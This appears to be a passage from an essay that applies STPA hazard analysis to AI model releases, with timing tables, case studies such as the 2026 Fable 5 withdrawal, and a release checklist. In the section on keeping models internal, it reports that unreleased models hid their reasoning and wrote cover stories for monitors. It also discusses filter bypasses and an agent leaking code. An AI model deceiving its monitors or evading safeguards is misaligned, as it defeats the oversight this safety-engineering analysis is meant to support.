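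Whether the original filter was an unsafe control action under P4 depends on what blocked users could do instead. Someone asking about a blood test still got an answer from Opus 5, a capable model, so the filter was probably more inconvenient than dangerous. A hospital team with an urgent question that Opus 5 could not answer would have a stronger case for calling the filter unsafe. Anthropic's alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months, which would have kept it from people with no interest in biology.

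**The wrong people.** An application process can admit applicants who lie and reject honest ones. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and they could do this in an application. A small clinic may need help with its security but have nobody with the time or credentials to apply. In both cases, "vetted organisations" could be the right level of access and the wrong people could still get the model. An analyst should therefore consider who the users are separately from how many there are.

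Some adjustments can depend on the task instead of the user. Since version 5.1, Fable has let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, while its filters still block riskier cybersecurity work. Defenders who only need to find flaws in their own programs can do so without applying for access.

### Withdrawing a model that others can replace

P6 resembles what Anthropic says happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department made it withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The concern was a report that someone had used Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* says that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

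If that is right, the withdrawal took the models away from customers but left the reported ability available to everyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, although it says it reviewed the evidence with the government and with partners including Amazon. Its comparison also covers only one technique. Officials who had seen a way past the safeguards could reasonably have worried that it might work for more harmful requests.

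The order would count as unsafe only if both parts of the context in P6 were true. Other models had to have the same dangerous ability, which Anthropic tested, and people had to depend on the withdrawn models enough that losing them led to harm. An apology to customers for the disruption shows that some were inconvenienced. To establish H5, an analyst would need to find, for example, a security team that could not fix a serious flaw while the models were unavailable.

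### Keeping a model inside the company

Some people at the leading companies doubt that their newest models should go to outsiders under any access level. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some have hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't give the number of employees who share their view, but both companies treated the problem as serious in their replies.

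One proposal is to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the companies. In the worked example, this means withholding R2 while R1 stays in force. Misuse by outsiders (H1) would become much less likely, at least while nobody steals the model, but this would do nothing about internal use that exceeds the company's oversight (H3). Mills notes that unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, so keeping them from the public had not protected other people's computers.

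An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost. It said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. A slower release helps with H3 only if the company also restricts or supervises what the model does before release.

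N2 covers that supervision, which is easy to neglect when everyone is focused on the launch. As Carlucci and colleagues found with their coding agent, supervision that comes too late can make an otherwise valid control ineffective, and tests of the model alone may miss the delay.

Keeping a model internal also reduces the feedback a company receives. OpenAI's own tests missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o, which became clear within days of release. The loss of feedback is a good reason to let outside evaluators examine models that a company intends to keep for itself, but a poor reason to release a model that may be uncontrollable, because release also exposes people to the harm, as it did with GPT-4o. If the company cannot control a model even internally, withholding R2 is not enough, and it has to restrict or end its own use as well. Some of Mills's sources would go further and stop training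 new models, a command that comes before R1.

### When defenders need the model

Withholding a model from outsiders can cause harm of its own. Suppose that a developer has a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and hospitals and power companies have asked to use it. Two variables matter most: whether someone could misuse the access they would get, and whether they need the model to prevent an attack. Thomas's method of testing every context gives four cases:

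| Could someone misuse the access? | Do defenders need the model? | Hazard if the developer opens access? | Hazard if it does not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes (H5) |
| Yes | No | Yes (H1) | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes (H1) | Yes (H5) |

The bottom row is a conflict like the one Thomas found in the nuclear plant's valve. A developer that treats release as a yes-or-no question has to accept one of the hazards, but it may be able to move to a safer row by changing the setting. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public and gave to defenders. It has since added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the program. Wider access helps more defenders, but it also creates more chances for a stolen password or a dishonest employee to move the release from the second row to the fourth.

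These answers require a broader reading of H5, the hazard that people lose a model they depend on, because that definition leaves out a hospital that never had the model. The simplest solution is to let H5 cover people who need a model to prevent one of the listed losses and have no adequate substitute, whether they lose the model or never receive it. N1 then belongs in the catalogue if attackers already have a comparable model, but not if the defenders' existing tools are good enough.

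### Whether H5 lets commercial interests in

A sceptic could object that a company earns money from releasing models and can always find somebody who would benefit. Because H5 counts forgone benefits as a hazard, it could give an executive who wants to launch a respectable argument that delay is unsafe. This worry is realistic, since employees told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety.

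STPA has no safeguard against this. Stakeholders choose the losses, and the sample list in the *STPA Handbook* includes loss of customer satisfaction alongside loss of life. A company could add "loss of revenue", follow the rest of the method correctly, and end up listing every postponed launch as a hazard.

The narrow reading of H5 excludes most arguments that delaying a release is hazardous. To invoke H5, someone has to name the people who need the model, the harm they would otherwise suffer and the reason no alternative would do. "Customers would get a better coding assistant in March" meets none of these requirements. Neither does much of Anthropic's reason for releasing Fable 5 with a crude biology filter, which was that waiting would delay the model's potential benefits. The release may have been a sensible business decision and good for users, but the delay alone would not have been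 hazardous.

The handbook also recommends recording any losses that the analysis deliberately excludes, so a company can list lost revenue there, where staff and auditors will see it. Because the handbook's method traces every entry to particular losses, a reviewer can set aside the entries that rest on H5 and check whether the remaining ones still support a release. If they don't, the decision depends on claims about who needs the model.

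Those claims are the weak point, because the developer's sales staff know the customers best and have a reason to exaggerate. It would be safer to get the evidence from the defenders and have someone with no stake in the launch check it. Dropping H5 would avoid the problem, but the analysis would then leave out cases like a hospital losing access to a model during an attack.

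## Acting too early, too late, in the wrong order or for the wrong length of time

In entry N3, an incident team does not restrict a model while users are sharing a way past its filter. A team that restricts access a week later avoids N3, but an attack may already have happened. The last two types of unsafe control action cover such cases. The table below applies them to the same imagined developer, with T for a wrong time or order and D for a wrong duration.

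| Entry | Controller | Type | Release action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Leaders | provide too early | approval for internal use (R1) | before anyone on duty can answer the monitoring system's alerts | H3 |
| T2 | Leaders | provide too early | downloadable weights (R2) | before anyone has tested what the model can do without its safeguards | H1, H4 |
| T3 | Incident team | provides too late | a restriction (R4) | after people using a bypass have had time to do serious harm | H1 |
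| T4 | Leaders | provide too early | a withdrawal (R5) | before people who depend on a model that poses no urgent danger can switch to a substitute | H5 |
| T5 | Government | allows too early | renewed outside access (R2) | before tests show that a new safeguard stops the reported bypass and close variants of it | H1 |
| T6 | Government | allows too late | renewed outside access (R2) | after the danger has passed, while people who depend on the model have no adequate substitute | H5 |
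| T7 | Incident team | provides too late | a report to the authorities (R6) | after attackers have used the same method on another company's model | H1 |
| T8 | Leaders | provide in the wrong order | a public safety report (R6) | after the release, when outside experts could have spotted a missing test | H2 |
| D1 | Product teams | stop too soon | a safeguard (R3) | while people can still reach a model that needs it | H1 |
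| D2 | Product teams | apply for too long | an emergency filter (R3) | after a narrower filter would do, while this one blocks work for which people have no adequate substitute | H5 |

Only safeguards have D entries. Lifting a restriction or withdrawal too soon or too late counts as mistimed access, as in T5 and T6.

Capability thresholds cover little of this. The threshold rule requires *S*, the safeguards for a dangerous model, to be true when the developer releases it. This puts safeguards before release but doesn't require them to keep working afterwards. To rule out D1, the developer would need a stronger condition in every domain where the model is over the threshold:

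*S*ᵢ(*t*) is true at every time *t* from release until access ends

Even this condition sets no deadline for restricting the model if a safeguard fails, or if testers discover after release that its ability was already above the threshold. OpenAI's 30-minute rule sets one, but only for training and evaluation.

### How fast a restriction has to be

Suppose that users start to share a bypass, a way of getting a model to do what its filter should block. A restriction will prevent serious harm only if

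time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to serious harm

Both sides count from the moment the bypass starts to circulate. In this example, with invented numbers, someone could use it to do serious harm after 48 hours:

| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Act | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 30 h | 20 h | 4 h | 54 h | 6 hours too late |
| Engineers build a faster switch | 30 h | 20 h | 1 h | 51 h | 3 hours too late |
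| The incident team can restrict access without asking the leaders | 30 h | 2 h | 4 h | 36 h | 12 hours to spare |
| Staff read reports of bypasses day and night | 10 h | 20 h | 4 h | 34 h | 14 hours to spare |

Even an instant switch would leave the company two hours late here. The developer can save far more time by changing who may decide, which requires almost no engineering. The drawback is that a team with two hours to decide will sometimes restrict a model for no good reason, and could cut off defenders who need it (P5). That mistake is easier to tolerate if the team, or someone else on duty, can also restore access quickly.

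The developer has less influence over the time to serious harm. It can lengthen that time by adding safeguards that make a bypass slow or expensive to use and by releasing the model to a small group first, but it will never know the time precisely. STPA uses worst-case assumptions, so an analyst would compare the longest plausible response time with the shortest plausible time to harm. The average response time is a poor guide because a decision that takes 2 hours on a Tuesday afternoon may take 20 on a Saturday night.

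The condition can also be impossible to meet, because someone who finds a bypass and keeps it secret may do harm before anyone detects it. In that case only the safeguards already in place can help, so being able to respond quickly is a poor reason to release a model with weak safeguards.

Anthropic announced changes in June 2026 that bear on these terms. It is creating a team to watch the main channels for bypass reports around the clock, which should shorten detection. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is also drafting a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The draft has four criteria: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily people can find the method. The last two are rough estimates of the time to harm. An agreed scale could also shorten the decision, because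 people would not have to debate what counts as serious while a bypass is spreading.

The company promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms that a bypass belongs to the most severe class, but it sets no limit on how long confirmation may take. Its example of that class is a bypass that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, and by then the company has missed the deadline in T3. A time limit on confirming less extreme cases would probably prevent more harm.

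### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The invented hours can be compared with real ones from the US government's order of 12 June 2026. The times in the table are US Eastern and come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and from Anthropic.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
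| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got past Fable's safeguards |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable |
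| 26 June | The department lets a set of US organisations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable returns to the public |

Anthropic cut off access less than five hours after the letter arrived. A disagreement over whether to act at all had taken up most of the preceding day, so a faster switch would have made little difference here too.

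The warning may have reached the government partly by luck. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised it on a call with White House officials that he had scheduled for another purpose. Axios reported that Amazon called officials to share its report and that at least five other companies also called. In both accounts, officials relied on calls from executives rather than a regular channel for such reports, and an analyst looking for missing feedback would start with the lack of that channel.

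The letter barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using the models, but it did not order a complete shutdown. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". In the worked example's terms, the company received an order to restrict (R4) and could obey it only by withdrawing (R5). The government seems to have wanted that result. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that the models would have to go offline and phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal.

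### Why the government acted

The government has not published its evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' accounts, which are very different. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that a trusted partner of both sides demonstrated a bypass serious enough to make a cyberweapon work, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or pull the model, and that it imposed export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's "recklessness".

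Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It says the flaws the bypass exposed were minor and already known. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders later made a similar case in an open letter.

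Politics may have influenced the June order. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the defence secretary celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to apply the same controls to other models with comparable abilities. None of this proves that the security concern was a pretext, and the independent experts could judge only the report they saw. But without a published reason, nobody outside the government can tell which danger the order was meant to end, or when that danger had ended.

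### Lifting the restriction too soon or too late

That gap makes T5 and T6 hard to apply. Both depend on when the danger passes, and the two sides disagree even about whether the first safeguards were good enough. The official who spoke to Axios said Anthropic had come to Washington wanting to show that it had already solved the problem. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main testers of AI models, found the changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more changes. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

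If the official is right, returning the models after the first round of fixes would have been an example of T5. The final fix was a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. This is good evidence that the classifier stops that technique but weaker evidence that it stops others, which is why T5 also covers close variants. Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to submit further bypasses only when Fable was coming back.

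For T6, an analyst would need the date on which the new classifier first passed the government's tests. If it passed on 29 June, the agencies moved quickly, but if it passed on 18 June, people who depended on the models waited almost two weeks for signatures. The published accounts don't give this date, only that the heads of various agencies approved the changes gradually. A developer or agency could avoid this problem by writing down, on the day it imposes a restriction, which test result would end the restriction.

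The order may also have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein warned that shutting out foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix a model. Anthropic's foreign employees regained access to Mythos on 26 June, under a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press. There is no public evidence of how much time, if any, the company lost. A restriction will tend to last too long if it stops people from fixing the problem that prompted it, so an analyst should check that the repair team keeps its access.

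Access returned in stages, starting with Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards. That order is easier to justify because Mythos went back only to organisations the government had approved, whereas Fable had to be safe with anyone. Fable came back with a new classifier that flags more harmless requests during routine coding, which Anthropic says it will refine. If the company leaves the classifier unchanged after a narrower one would work, and people with no adequate substitute need the blocked help, it becomes an example of D2.

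The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. It also calls for published criteria, a written finding of broad and continuing harm, and notice to congressional committees within 48 hours. The June order lasted 19 days, so the expiry date would not have shortened it, but officials and the company would have known that it could not continue past 30 days without new evidence.

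With an expiry date, an agency that does nothing returns the model to the public and risks T5, instead of keeping it offline and risking T6. The requirement for *new* evidence increases the risk of T5, since a bypass that is still unfixed on day 30 may be as dangerous as it was on day 1, with nothing new to report. Letting the government renew an order by showing that the repair has failed a test would solve this.

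The same uncertainty soon affected a model that had never been public. On 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that the go-ahead for a broad launch came on 8 July. The delay was short, at twelve days, but the administration has kept its framework for such reviews secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay ended because tests had finished or for some other reason.

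### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Developers could still use the older model through the API. Unlike the April rollback, this was a product decision, and OpenAI did not claim that the model had become dangerous. Many users complained that they had built their work around it, and some had grown attached to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised within a day to bring it back for paying subscribers. He later said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on for their work, and that the company would give plenty of notice before retiring GPT-4o again.

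This is close to T4. For most people, losing GPT-4o was probably an annoyance, not H5, because GPT-5 could do the same tasks. Someone who relied on it for emotional support might have had a stronger claim. The analyst would then also have to consider H2, since heavy reliance on an agreeable chatbot can itself be harmful. Either way, OpenAI could easily have given notice, which would have allowed these users time to adjust.

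Giving notice is dangerous in an emergency, because two weeks' warning before closing a serious bypass would give attackers two weeks to use it. Under the timing condition, the developer should act first and help the affected users afterwards if harm could come within hours. If waiting creates no risk of serious harm, it can give as much notice as its users need. When OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it announced the 13 February 2026 date about two weeks ahead.

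OpenAI could undo its August removal on its own, and doing so took days. Undoing the June withdrawal took almost three weeks, and Anthropic needed several agencies to agree. A controller who can withdraw a model alone but needs many approvals to restore it will be quick to withdraw and slow to restore. That may be right for a dangerous model, but the people who set up this arrangement should expect T6 to be its usual failure.

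### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Reports can also come too late to be useful. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both require developers to report critical safety incidents, but on different schedules:

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that one has |
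| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months | Every three months, unless the parties agree another schedule |

California's usual deadline for reporting an incident is five times as long as New York's, but it is only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury (Goodwin, 2025).

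When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose that by noon on Tuesday a company has logs that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, but its lawyers don't formally agree until noon on Friday. Under the New York wording described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the report is due at noon on Friday. If only the formal determination counted, the report would be due the following Monday, and a company could gain time by delaying that determination.

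In many cases, neither deadline is fast enough to stop the original incident. In the example with the 48-hour limit, detection took 30 hours, so even a report within 24 hours of discovery could arrive at hour 54. The reports are more useful for preventing T7, because the authorities can warn other developers before the same thing happens to them. But both states ask only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use, which would help little with such a warning. A developer that wanted to prevent T7 would also explain privately how the attack worked.

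The laws also don't require developers to report many warning signs. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the incidents the state covers, including tampering that causes serious harm, loss of control that leads to injury or major damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. A bypass that nobody has used to hurt anyone, which is how Anthropic described the one in June, would probably not qualify. Even if the June bypass had qualified, a report due 15 days after 11 June could have arrived as late as 26 June, when the government was already restoring access to Mythos. Developers therefore need a separate rule for near misses, with a shorter deadline than the law's.

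### Publishing the safety report after the model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and soon made it available to free users of its chatbot. It did not publish a model card, a document summarising a model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April, 22 days later. In the meantime, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had held back the card because the release was experimental. She said the company had already tested the model for safety, including with simulated attacks. Google planned to publish the card when the model became generally available.

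If the tests came first, Google's leaders had the results when they decided, and the late card did not distort their process model. Only outsiders lacked the information. That makes T8 a weaker entry than most in the table, because late publication leads to a hazard only if a reader would have noticed something the company had missed. For example, OpenAI ran no tests for sycophancy on its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and an outside expert who saw the list of tests might have asked why. But the expert would have had to see the list before the launch, and someone at the company would have had to be willing to wait for the answer.

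Google's "experimental" label is harder to defend, because it may tell users to expect faults but doesn't reduce the number of people who could be harmed. The access level is a better guide to when the documents are due. A trial with fifty testers can reasonably come before a full report because it may supply some of the report's results, but that reason doesn't justify opening the model to everyone before the report.

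California has since passed SB 53, which, according to Brookings, requires developers to publish a transparency report before they release or modify a frontier model. The report must summarize the model's abilities, its intended uses and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. Publishing it three weeks after a full public release would now be hard to reconcile with that rule. However, the law allows a developer to publish the report and release the model at the same time, and it exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore comply without giving outsiders any time to find mistakes before the release. To rule out T8, its checklist would need to set a minimum interval between the report and the release.

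### When nobody can withdraw the model

Every calculation so far assumes that the developer can still act. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, launched its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. For the first 12 days, the company could restrict or withdraw the model. Since then, R4 and R5 have applied only to the copies that Moonshot runs. For a copy on someone else's computer, the time to act is in effect infinite, so better detection or decision-making cannot satisfy the timing condition.

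Governments face a similar limit. The law firm Paul, Weiss pointed out after the June withdrawal that action after a release may fail, particularly with open-source models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

An interval between launch and publication gives a developer its last chance to find a problem and stop publication. Twelve days can be long enough to find some problems. Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards within two days of its release, and the sycophancy in GPT-4o was evident within three. But however long the interval is, it tests the model only with the developer's filters and monitoring in place, so T2 requires a test without the safeguards.

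A developer can also change what the weights contain. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Unlike a filter, this safeguard goes wherever the weights go, although someone with enough data and computing power could train the ability back in. The model was still far more capable of hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. Moonshot could adjust that trade-off until 4 November.

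## Turning the catalogue into a release checklist

The two tables of unsafe control actions for the imagined developer have twenty entries, and a full catalogue could have hundreds. No committee could work through that many in a launch meeting, and many would not help it decide. The catalogue is most useful earlier, while engineers can still choose which safeguards to build, who gets which powers and what information those people receive.

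A release checklist is much shorter than the catalogue because it needs only the questions whose answers can differ between releases and that someone can check before the release. For example, engineers could design a service to shut itself down whenever its filter stops. The entry about filters stopping too soon (D1) would stay in the catalogue, but at each launch staff would only have to check that the automatic shutdown had worked in a test, instead of asking whether a colleague had remembered to switch the filter on.

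### Four classes of loss scenario

An analyst has to know how an unsafe control action could come about to write a good question about it. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sorts loss scenarios into four classes, one for each part of the control loop. His example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs unfolded as planned during descent, and the footpad sensors picked up the vibration and sent a brief touchdown signal. The computer then shut down the engines, as its designers had specified, and the lander hit the surface at about 80 km/h.

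The unsafe control action was that the computer shut down the engines while the lander was in the air. The four classes cover different ways to get that result:

| Class | Where the problem is | On the lander |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controller | The sensors correctly show that the lander is in the air, but the computer shuts down the engines anyway |
| 2 | Feedback | The lander is in the air, but the sensors do not show it |
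| 3 | Control path | The computer does not send the command, but the engines receive one |
| 4 | Controlled process | The engines receive no command but stop anyway |

The vibration was a feedback problem, but Thomas shows that merely writing out the controller scenario suggests a rule that would have helped: the software must not shut down the engines without an active landing signal. The real software lacked this rule, and a safety assessment that looked for failed components had missed the omission.

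If the unsafe control action is a command that someone withholds, the last two classes instead cover cases where the controller gives the right command but it never arrives, or it arrives and the process does not respond. An example is a withdrawal order that nobody carries out.

In another tutorial, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), Thomas advises analysts to start with a few broad scenarios, look for solutions, and add detail only where they find no solution. Specialists can supply the detail. On one real project, they took less than 15 minutes to suggest why a controller would make a particular unsafe decision. Thomas acknowledges that the extra rules make his method slower to teach.

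### Three entries, step by step

In P3, leaders open a model to everyone when it can help a novice make a biological weapon and users can get past its filter. The controller constraint says that they must not do this. But the leaders can't observe either condition directly, so they have to rely on what testers tell them. The four classes suggest these scenarios:

- **Controller:** Testers report a working bypass, and the leaders launch anyway because a competitor is about to.
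- **Feedback:** Testers report no bypass, but they had only three days or attacked an earlier version of the filter.
- **Control path:** The leaders approve access for vetted laboratories, and a configuration error opens the model to everyone.
- **Process:** Nobody opens the model, but thieves steal the weights.

The feedback scenario leads to the main question, which is whether the final version of the filter has withstood attack by testers from outside the launch team. The safety officer should be responsible for answering it, because the leaders may already want to launch. The evidence is a dated report that lists the version, the testers, their methods and the hours they spent. It is due two working days before the decision, so the leaders have time to read it. If the answer is "no", only vetted users get the model. "We don't know" has to count as "no", because otherwise the company could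 make a release easier by testing less.

Agreeing on the consequence in advance also helps with the controller scenario. Leaders who want to launch despite a bypass would have to break a written rule, which is harder than discounting a report. The configuration error needs a separate question on launch day. Theft of the weights is a year-round problem for the security staff, so a question at launch would add little.

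The constraint does not cover what should happen if the leaders make the wrong decision. Carlucci and colleagues write their system constraints in three layers: avoid the hazardous state, detect and leave it if the system enters it, and recover from any losses. For P3, the second layer would require the company to restrict the model once someone shows that the filter fails. T3 is the entry for restricting it too late, and the next table converts both T3 and D1. The 24-hour limit is invented and leaves a margin before serious harm, which occurs at 48 hours in the earlier example.

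| Step | T3 | D1 |
|---|---|---|
| UCA | The incident team restricts access too late, after people using a bypass have had time to do serious harm | Product teams stop a filter too soon, while people can still reach a model that needs it |
| Constraint | The team must restrict access within 24 hours of a bypass starting to circulate | The teams must keep the filter running on every route to the model until access ends |
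| Controller scenario | The team waits for the leaders' permission | An engineer turns off the filter to fix a slow service and forgets to turn it back on |
| Feedback scenario | A report of the bypass sits in an inbox all weekend | The dashboard covers the chatbot but not contractors' traffic |
| Control path scenario | The order reaches the staff who run the chatbot but not those who run the API | A software update overwrites the setting that keeps the filter on |
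| Process scenario | Users who are already logged in keep their access | The filter is on, but an error makes it let everything through |
| Question | Did the team restrict access within 24 hours in an unannounced weekend drill? | Did every route to the model block today's test requests? |
| Owner | Safety officer | Monitoring team |
| Evidence | Times from the planted report to the end of access | Automatic log of requests and replies |
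| Deadline | In the 30 days before the decision | Every day while access lasts |
| If "no" | Only a small group gets access until a drill succeeds | The monitoring team closes the route until the filter works |

A drill is a good test for T3 because any of the four scenarios could make the team miss the limit. A manager who only asked whether the company had a procedure for restricting access could get a truthful "yes" without learning about any of these scenarios.

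D1 needs a question that staff keep answering after launch. Anthropic's classifiers missed some contractors' traffic for almost a year, and a check of the chatbot on launch day would not have revealed the gap. Test requests would have revealed it only if someone had sent them through the contractors' route, so the monitoring team also needs an up-to-date list of routes.

### A sample checklist

This checklist is for giving the public access to a model that runs on the developer's own computers. The code after each question identifies the catalogue entry it came from, and "yes" is always the safe answer. The time limits are placeholders.

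| Question | Owner | Evidence | Due | If "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did testers examine the exact version that will go out? (P3) | Safety officer | Matching version numbers | 5 days before the decision | Test again |
| 2. For each ability that may be above its threshold, have the final safeguards withstood attack by testers from outside the launch team? (P3) | Safety officer | Report with testers, methods and hours | 2 days before the decision | Vetted users only |
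| 3. Is there a test for every harmful behaviour that the company's own rules forbid? (P2) | Outside evaluator | List of behaviours beside list of tests | 10 days before the decision | Add the missing tests |
| 4. Has someone found the reason for every concern that testers raised? (P2) | Safety officer | Written reply to each tester | 2 days before the decision | Launch waits |
| 5. Did the incident team restrict access in time in an unannounced drill? (T3) | Safety officer | Log of the drill | In the 30 days before the decision | Small group only |
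| 6. Can staff return all users to the previous version within an hour? (N4) | Monitoring team | Log of a rehearsal | 5 days before the decision | Launch waits |
| 7. Do people whose medical or security work the filters block have an adequate substitute? (P4) | Adviser with no stake in the launch | Interviews with those affected | 5 days before the decision | Offer them vetted access |
| 8. Have outside experts had ten working days with the safety report? (T8) | Board's safety committee | Date of publication, experts' comments | Day of the decision | Launch waits |
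| 9. Do users have only the access that the leaders approved? (P3) | Monitoring team | Attempts from test accounts | Within an hour of launch | Close access |
| 10. Did every route to the model block today's test requests? (D1) | Monitoring team | Automatic log | Daily | Close the route |
| 11. Are reports of harm in ordinary use below the level that calls for a rollback? (N4) | Incident team | Number of reports and a sample | Daily at first, then weekly | Roll back |
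| 12. Have the authorities and other developers received details of every confirmed bypass? (T7) | Safety officer | Copies of the messages | Within 24 hours of confirmation | Send them immediately |

No owner is the leader who approves the launch, and in most cases the owner is checking someone else's work. The answer to question 6 may be "no" for reasons unrelated to the new model. One hazard listed by Carlucci and colleagues is a deployment that other systems have come to depend on so heavily that nobody can safely roll it back or shut it down.

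Each release action needs its own list. Approving internal use, for example, would draw on P1, T1 and N2. The developer could not use this checklist for downloadable weights, because it can't restrict, roll back or test copies on other people's computers. Most questions about releasing weights would be about what the model can do without safeguards (T2).

### When business pressure delays a shutdown

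Many of the consequences in the table depend on someone being free to carry them out. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius examines a case where they are not. A safety team can shut down an AI agent that works inside a company and might send its secret code to outsiders. The four types give one entry each:

| Type | What the safety team does |
|---|---|
| Not provided | Does not shut down the agent when code leaks |
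| Provided | Shuts down the agent when no code has leaked |
| Wrong time | Delays the shutdown after an attempted leak |
| Wrong duration | Keeps the agent shut down for too long after it has investigated the leak and taken the necessary action |

In the worked example, this command would be R5 applied to internal use. Mylius counts lost research productivity as a loss, so a mistaken shutdown could be unsafe just because it slows the company's research. Under the narrower H5, the shutdown would be unsafe only if people needed the agent to prevent more serious harm.

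Mylius then works out why the team might delay the shutdown. The team detects the attempted leak, so the feedback is fine, but the company is under competitive or economic pressure to finish an important research task. The team persuades itself that closer monitoring will be enough until the task is done. It also lacks the authority to enforce a shutdown if the research leaders resist, and the decision-makers underestimate the harm from a leak compared with the harm from delaying the research. The code is leaked, and the company has set a precedent for overriding security rules when they conflict with business priorities.

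Testing the agent alone would not reveal this problem. A drill might, if it took place during an important project and the research leaders did not know it was a drill. Giving the safety team formal power to act without permission would also help, but staff can still be afraid to use it. A checklist can require anyone who overrules a "no" to sign their name, give a reason and inform the board, though it can't force executives to accept the "no". Mylius chose the scenario as an illustration and does not claim it is more important than others.

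### Thresholds as part of the context

A capability threshold can supply one of the conditions in a UCA:

*Leaders provide outside access (R2) when the model is above threshold T and safeguard S is untested. [H1]*

This is stricter than the threshold rule, which required only that the safeguards be in place. A filter that nobody had attacked could satisfy that rule even if it didn't work.

However, the entry concerns the model's true ability, while question 2 on the checklist has to rely on a measurement. If testers underestimate that ability, question 2 does not cover the model, which is the same error that occurs under the threshold rule. Some other questions, such as the one about the drill, apply regardless of the score and would still offer some protection.

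Mylius suggests that STPA and the existing parts of safety frameworks can each provide information for the other. His tables cover more than a dozen practices, including these three:

| Practice | What it gives the STPA analyst | What the analysis can give back |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Conditions for unsafe control actions | Places where a threshold is missing |
| Model evaluations | Information for the controllers' process models | Requirements for new tests |
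| Emergency procedures | Control actions to analyse | Situations that need a procedure |

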